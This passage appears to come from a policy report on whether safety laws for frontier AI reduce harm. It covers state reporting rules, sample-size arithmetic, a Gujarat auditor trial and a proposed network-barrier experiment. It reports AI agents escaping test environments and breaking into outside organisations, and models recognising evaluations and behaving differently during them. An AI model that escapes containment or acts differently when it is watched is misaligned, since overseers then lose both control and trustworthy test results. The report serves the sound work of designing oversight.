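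Of the three states, only California had a reporting law in force, and it may not have covered these incidents. None of the accounts describes a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion, so deception is the only category likely to apply. An agent that leaves its test environment has arguably got around its developer's controls, but the law also requires that the agent used deception and that its conduct showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

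The exception for tests would not necessarily excuse a company from reporting. It covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and in the Hugging Face case, at least, the agents were being tested on other skills. A cautious company would probably report an incident like that one, but it could reasonably argue that it didn't have to.

If the Hugging Face attack did qualify, and OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. Under New York's 72-hour rule, it would have been due by 23 July. Neither state would have had to tell the public promptly. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems a better fit, with a deadline of about 25 July, but that report would also have gone to regulators, not the public.

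Anthropic's case shows why it matters when a reporting deadline starts. At least three months passed between the earliest breach and the public disclosure, but a deadline that runs from discovery does not penalise a company for discovering an incident late. The laws require a company to describe in its safety plan how it identifies incidents, but they do not set a standard for how quickly it should find them.

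### Whether the laws have reduced harm

No study appears to have measured the effect of any of these laws on harm. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect in January 2027, and Illinois's requirements for safety plans and audits take effect a year later. California's law has been in force since January 2026, but there is no official count of critical safety incidents from before then to serve as a baseline.

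The incidents that the states count may also be too rare for a statistical test. If there were one a year and a law halved the rate, the formula in the first section implies that detecting the change would take about 47 years of data before the law and 47 after it. Counts that included less serious events would need fewer years, but the state laws do not require companies to report those events.

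Researchers will be able to measure compliance sooner, by checking whether companies published their plans on time and, from 2028, whether Illinois's auditors found violations. But as with car inspections and electronic driving logs, better compliance may not mean less harm. A company could get a good audit result by following its plan even if its models had not become safer.

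## Which conditions for success hold in frontier AI

The rules that reduced harm in the six cases tended to share seven conditions, though no single case met them all. The harm was frequent enough to count, and people understood its causes well enough for a device to interrupt them. An outsider could check compliance, and whoever did so was competent and independent. Renewal came before the protection faded, the hazard changed more slowly than the rule, and the activity could not easily move out of the rule's reach. Because these seven conditions come from six cases, they are closer to a checklist than to a finding.

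Frontier AI meets few of these conditions for catastrophic harms, but more for narrower hazards, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test environment.

### Catastrophes are too rare to count

Needle injuries were common enough for researchers to measure a fall, while fatal airline crashes were too rare to show what the 1,500-hour rule achieved. AI catastrophes of the size that the state laws define would be rarer still. Suppose that one is expected every ten years and that a rule halves the rate. The formula for counts in the first section gives

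n ≈ 7.84 × (0.1 + 0.05) / (0.1 − 0.05)² ≈ 470 years

of data before the rule and another 470 after it. Even if the rule prevented nine catastrophes in ten, it would take about 106 years on each side.

Regulators do not always need a trend before they act, because investigators can learn from a single AI incident, as they did from the airliner crash near Cali. Investigating one incident can reveal a missing safeguard, but not how many catastrophes the safeguard prevents.

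### Whether near misses can stand in for catastrophes

A near miss is an event that could have caused the harm but did not, such as an agent leaving its test environment without damaging anything. If there were 20 a year and a rule halved them, detecting the change would take about two and a half years of data on each side. The difficulty is that near misses are only one term in a product:

catastrophes = near misses × share of near misses that become catastrophes

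A fall in near misses implies a similar fall in catastrophes only if the ratio of catastrophes to near misses stays constant. Researchers know fairly well what share of needle injuries lead to infection, but even that share fell once staff had better drugs.

Near misses can also stay level while harm falls. Judging survival gear in Alaska by sinkings instead of deaths would have suggested that the gear did nothing. Judging the electronic logging rule for truck drivers' hours by violations could lead to the opposite error, because violations fell sharply and crashes did not.

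Nobody can estimate this share for AI, because the catastrophes have not happened. Researchers could partly validate near misses by comparing them with moderately severe harms. For example, they could check whether companies with more minor escapes by AI agents also have more break-ins at outside organisations, and whether a safeguard that reduces the escapes also reduces the break-ins. A consistent link would justify using escapes as an outcome measure for that hazard. It would provide little evidence about the risk of someone using a model to design a weapon, because that does not require an agent to escape.

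The count also depends on how hard companies look for near misses. Better monitoring would raise it, much as Türkiye's safety law raised recorded injuries, and a fine for every near miss would give companies a reason to stop looking. A useful count would need a fixed, automatic detection method and little or no penalty for what it finds.

### A known path from cause to harm

A safety device works only if its designers know which step to intervene at, as the makers of safety needles did for needlestick injuries that happen after the needle is used.

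Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that regulators can set design standards or safety tests for a fairly stable class of products whose problems have well-understood causes, but that AI rarely meets these conditions. AI systems differ in design, training and use, and a fault can come from the hardware, software, data or training. For example, a ban on using race as an input would not stop discrimination if a model learned to discriminate from postcodes that correlate with race.

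The argument is strong for AI as a whole but weaker for particular hazards. Boatmen in 1852 did not fully understand why boilers burst, yet checks on iron, valves and water supply probably saved many lives. Some routes to harm in frontier AI are at least as clear. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and blocking outside connections would close that route whatever the model was trying to do. No comparable safeguard exists against a model that gives its developer subtly false answers.

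### Tests that a model can recognise

A requirement that a model behave safely is much harder to check than a smoking ban, because the model may recognise the test and behave differently during it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to tell tests from real use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, showed them to each model, and asked up to five questions about each record. One question was whether the interaction came from a benchmark or from a live service. A record's score was the share of answers that classed it as a test. They summarised the results with a measure called AUROC:

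AUROC = probability that a random test record scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting as half

On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored best, though Anthropic's three models also increased in size, from its smallest type to its largest. Part of the score may reflect format, because 44 per cent of the real records showed agents at work, compared with only 24 per cent of the tests.

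The study tested what models can recognise when asked, but not whether they act on it. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, which assumes that the models answered honestly. In other research they cite, altering the internal signals associated with awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour, which suggests that awareness can affect behaviour.

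A model's awareness of being tested has already disrupted at least one assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was aligned, meaning whether it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. A model that recognised a test without mentioning it would be a harder problem, because the evaluator would have no reason to doubt the result.

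Car regulators have already faced the same problem. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites Volkswagen's diesel scandal as an example of a company exploiting loopholes in a rule. Volkswagen's software recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution while they ran. Engineers wrote that deception into the software, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

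The best way to deal with a model's awareness of being tested is to inspect the safeguards around the model. For example, an inspector can run an ordinary program that tries to make an outside connection and see whether the test environment blocks it. The model does not take part, so its awareness cannot affect the result. This approach suits network barriers, access controls and record-keeping, but it cannot show whether a model would help a user build a weapon.

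### The Gujarat auditing trial

The steamboat Acts cannot show how much it matters who pays an inspector, because the 1852 Act changed many other things at the same time. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much better evidence. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose, paid and checked the auditors of industrial plants.

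From 1996, certain highly polluting plants had to hire a private firm to audit them every year. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the trial. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

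The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A lottery put 233 of them under a new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for proper measurements and a modest profit.
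- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old arrangement, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty between the two groups. The percentages below follow from the researchers' regression estimates.

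| Pollution readings within the legal limit | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to repeat readings | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The new arrangement removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. Under the old one, auditors tended to report figures just below the limit. They put 73 per cent of readings for dust from boilers between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from honest firms joining the scheme.

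About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower under the new arrangement, by 0.21 standard deviations (95 per cent interval about 0.02 to 0.41). A few very dirty plants under the old arrangement account for part of this difference. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, which is barely significant.

Most of the reduction came from plants far above the limit, so compliance in the final survey rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases above ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution because the regulator punished the worst violations they could reveal.

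The trial tested the four parts together, so we cannot tell from it which mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new arrangement was offered it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the effect might shrink over time, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

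### Auditors for AI companies

The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 resemble Gujarat's old arrangement in the two respects that seem to create the conflict of interest.

| | Gujarat, old | Gujarat, new | Illinois AI audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A lottery | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The company |
| What pay depends on | Agreement with the plant | Flat fee, later accuracy | Not the result |
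| Check on the auditor's work | Certification every two years | Unannounced repeat readings | Officials can ask for further access |
| What the auditor examines | Pollution and its control | Pollution and its control | Compliance with the law and the company's own plan |

Illinois forbids paying auditors based on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. California's planned register will let officials remove auditors for misconduct, but officials in Gujarat had that power too, and it did not keep auditors honest. On the other hand, an AI auditor will have only a few clients, all of them prominent, and might lose its reputation over one bad report. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may matter more in a concentrated market, but they point out that American financial auditing and credit rating have also needed oversight.

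A state could adapt the Gujarat arrangement fairly cheaply. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for part of the cost of administering their laws, and could use the same fee to pay auditors they assign. Assignments might have to last two or three years, because an auditor needs time to learn a company's systems and there may be few competent firms.

An auditor's work would be harder to repeat in frontier AI than in pollution control, where a second team can measure the same chimney and compare the numbers. Two competent teams could reasonably disagree about whether a company has followed a vaguely worded safety plan, and their disagreement would not show that either was dishonest. For repeat checks to work, the duty must therefore be specific enough that competent teams would agree on whether a company had met it.

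In other respects AI companies are easier to inspect than factories. Inspectors could visit every large developer each year because there are so few. Agents also work through computers that can record each command, whereas steamboat inspectors had no such record of who had let the boiler water run low. The records that Li and colleagues collected include cases in which coding agents took unauthorised actions or deleted data, so researchers can examine the steps that led to these mistakes.

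### Renewal and a changing hazard

Yearly inspections would be frequent enough to address most of the causes of fading in the earlier cases, but an AI company may replace its model before the next inspection. An audit in December could then examine safeguards for a model no longer in use. Inspections could instead follow the release of each new or substantially changed model, when the state laws already require a transparency report. This would not cover models that a company uses only internally, so those would need a fixed schedule.

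The hazard in frontier AI also changes. The FAA took 25 years to replace its first terrain-warning rule, but the terrain stayed the same during that time. A test of dangerous behaviour that works on this year's models may fail on next year's if those models recognise the test more easily.

A rule can last longer if it applies to something more stable than the model's behaviour. For example, an agent needs some connection to reach an outside computer, however capable it becomes. It may find a connection that the engineers overlooked, so inspectors would still have to update the list of connections they check. A legislature can leave those updates to an agency.

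### Moving the activity elsewhere

A rule protects nobody if the dangerous activity moves out of its reach, as when steamboat owners sought lenient inspectors in other districts.

AI companies can train a model in one place and sell access to it almost anywhere. A duty that applies to every model sold in a large market is therefore harder to avoid than one that depends on where the computers are. But agents have broken into outside systems during tests, before any sale, and a company could move its tests abroad. Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can run copies that no inspector knows about.

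The small number of companies that can afford to train a frontier model helps here too. These companies would lose customers and staff if they left California or the European Union. If several governments shared the same rules, companies would have fewer places to move to avoid them. The common definitions in California, New York and Illinois are a start, although the three states differ on audits.

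### Specific rules or duties to manage risk

Instead of naming a precaution, a statute can require a company to manage risk by identifying its own hazards, choosing precautions and continuing to check that they work. Coglianese and Crum prefer this approach for AI and compare it to a leash, which allows movement but needs a person to hold it. They argue that fixed rules would soon become outdated, block useful innovation and require knowledge that regulators lack. They make an exception for narrow uses, such as an AI-assisted braking system, which could reasonably have to pass the same performance test as other brakes.

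Companies could build on existing general standards for managing risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several, including one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and another from the International Organization for Standardization. But a company required to follow a risk-management process can complete every step and still reach a convenient conclusion.

Schuett and colleagues propose that governments first require companies to follow broad principles, with close supervision by regulators and outside parties. Governments would also quickly build up their own expertise, and the requirements would probably become more specific as good practice emerged. Specific rules are easier to enforce but encourage superficial compliance, while principles adapt better but leave more room for dispute. The right balance can differ between requirements.

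The proposal assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood, that companies are best placed to invent precautions and that their incentives differ from the public interest. Schuett and colleagues accept that more specific rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. They also note that American nuclear regulators moved in the opposite direction, starting with detailed requirements, which failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and shifting towards broader principles from the 1990s. But those regulators started with more expertise than the industry, which is not true of AI regulators.

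The state AI laws have adopted the broad principles without much of the supervision, even with Illinois's audits. This is weaker than what either Coglianese and Crum or Schuett and colleagues recommend, because both proposals rely on someone watching the company closely.

A stricter option is approval regulation, in which a company must carry out prescribed tests and obtain a licence before release, as drug makers do. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that this fits frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, and many organisations take part in building and using a model. They think better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and recommends that governments prepare for approval regulation, but with several other measures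 in place first.

Recent American experience shows the problems with vetting AI models without a published standard. A 2026 commentary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes government vetting under a White House executive order on frontier AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable was unavailable for weeks, and OpenAI delayed ChatGPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. According to the commentary, nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato generally opposes such vetting, but the criticism would also matter to supporters, since companies need to know a standard to meet it. Licensing also depends on reliable tests, and evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make the results misleading.

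None of the six cases compares a specific rule with a duty to manage risk, so they cannot show which works better. They do suggest that specific rules are likely to work for network barriers, protection of model weights and incident counts, which have clear purposes and which an outsider can check. Judging whether a new model has a dangerous capability still needs a flexible duty to manage risk, with a competent reviewer who can reject a poor answer.

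### A rule that could be tested

A legislature could write a specific duty whose effect researchers could measure. For example, it could require that whenever an agent that can run commands is in training or under test, a device outside the agent's control must block every network connection that is not on an approved list. This would be an equipment rule aimed at the kind of break-in that happened several times in 2026.

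The outcome measure would be escapes per thousand hours of agents' work. An escape occurs when an agent gains access to a computer outside the approved list, and all access resulting from one fault counts as one escape. Every team would file its list and install an independent traffic recorder before the rule took effect anywhere. Otherwise, better detection could hide a real fall in escapes.

Each company would divide its test environments into many groups and randomly choose half of them to get the barrier in January. The rest would get it in July, and researchers would compare the two halves over the six months in between. This would be better than randomising whole companies, which would give too few combinations. If three of six companies started early, there would be only 20 ways to choose them, so even the most favourable result would have a one-tailed p-value of 0.05.

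Detecting a halving of escapes would require about 47 expected escapes in the groups that start late, by the formula in the first section. If the barrier prevented nine escapes in ten, about 11 would be enough. If escapes came in clusters, so that their variance was three times the mean, those numbers would triple. Public reports describe far fewer incidents, so the recorders would have to find many minor escapes that companies do not now disclose. If they found almost none, the trial could not measure the barrier's benefit, but legislators would learn that such escapes were rare.

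Each month, inspectors would make unannounced checks on a random 20 per cent of the environments that should have the barrier. They would run a program that tries every known way out, so no model could recognise the test and change the result. If a company left ten environments unprotected, the chance of catching at least one that month would be about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The state would assign and pay the inspectors, and a second team would repeat some of their checks, as in Gujarat. Comparing pass rates for older and newer barriers would show whether the protection fades.

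The main objection is that the late groups would go six months without a safeguard that probably works. Safety rules often start in stages, as the terrain-warning rule did, and a lottery would only change how regulators choose the order. Environments for the most capable models could get the barrier immediately and stay out of the lottery, but the trial would then provide no direct evidence about them.

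Behaviour inside the companies could also distort the result. Engineers who learned from the early groups might fix the late ones too, which would make the barrier look less effective than it is. Teams might move risky tests to environments without the barrier, which would make it look more effective. Companies would therefore have to assign tests to environments before the lottery and report any later moves. If the barriers passed their checks but escapes did not fall, agents would probably be leaving by routes that the inspectors' program does not test. Inspectors could use the traffic records to find those routes and add them to the program.
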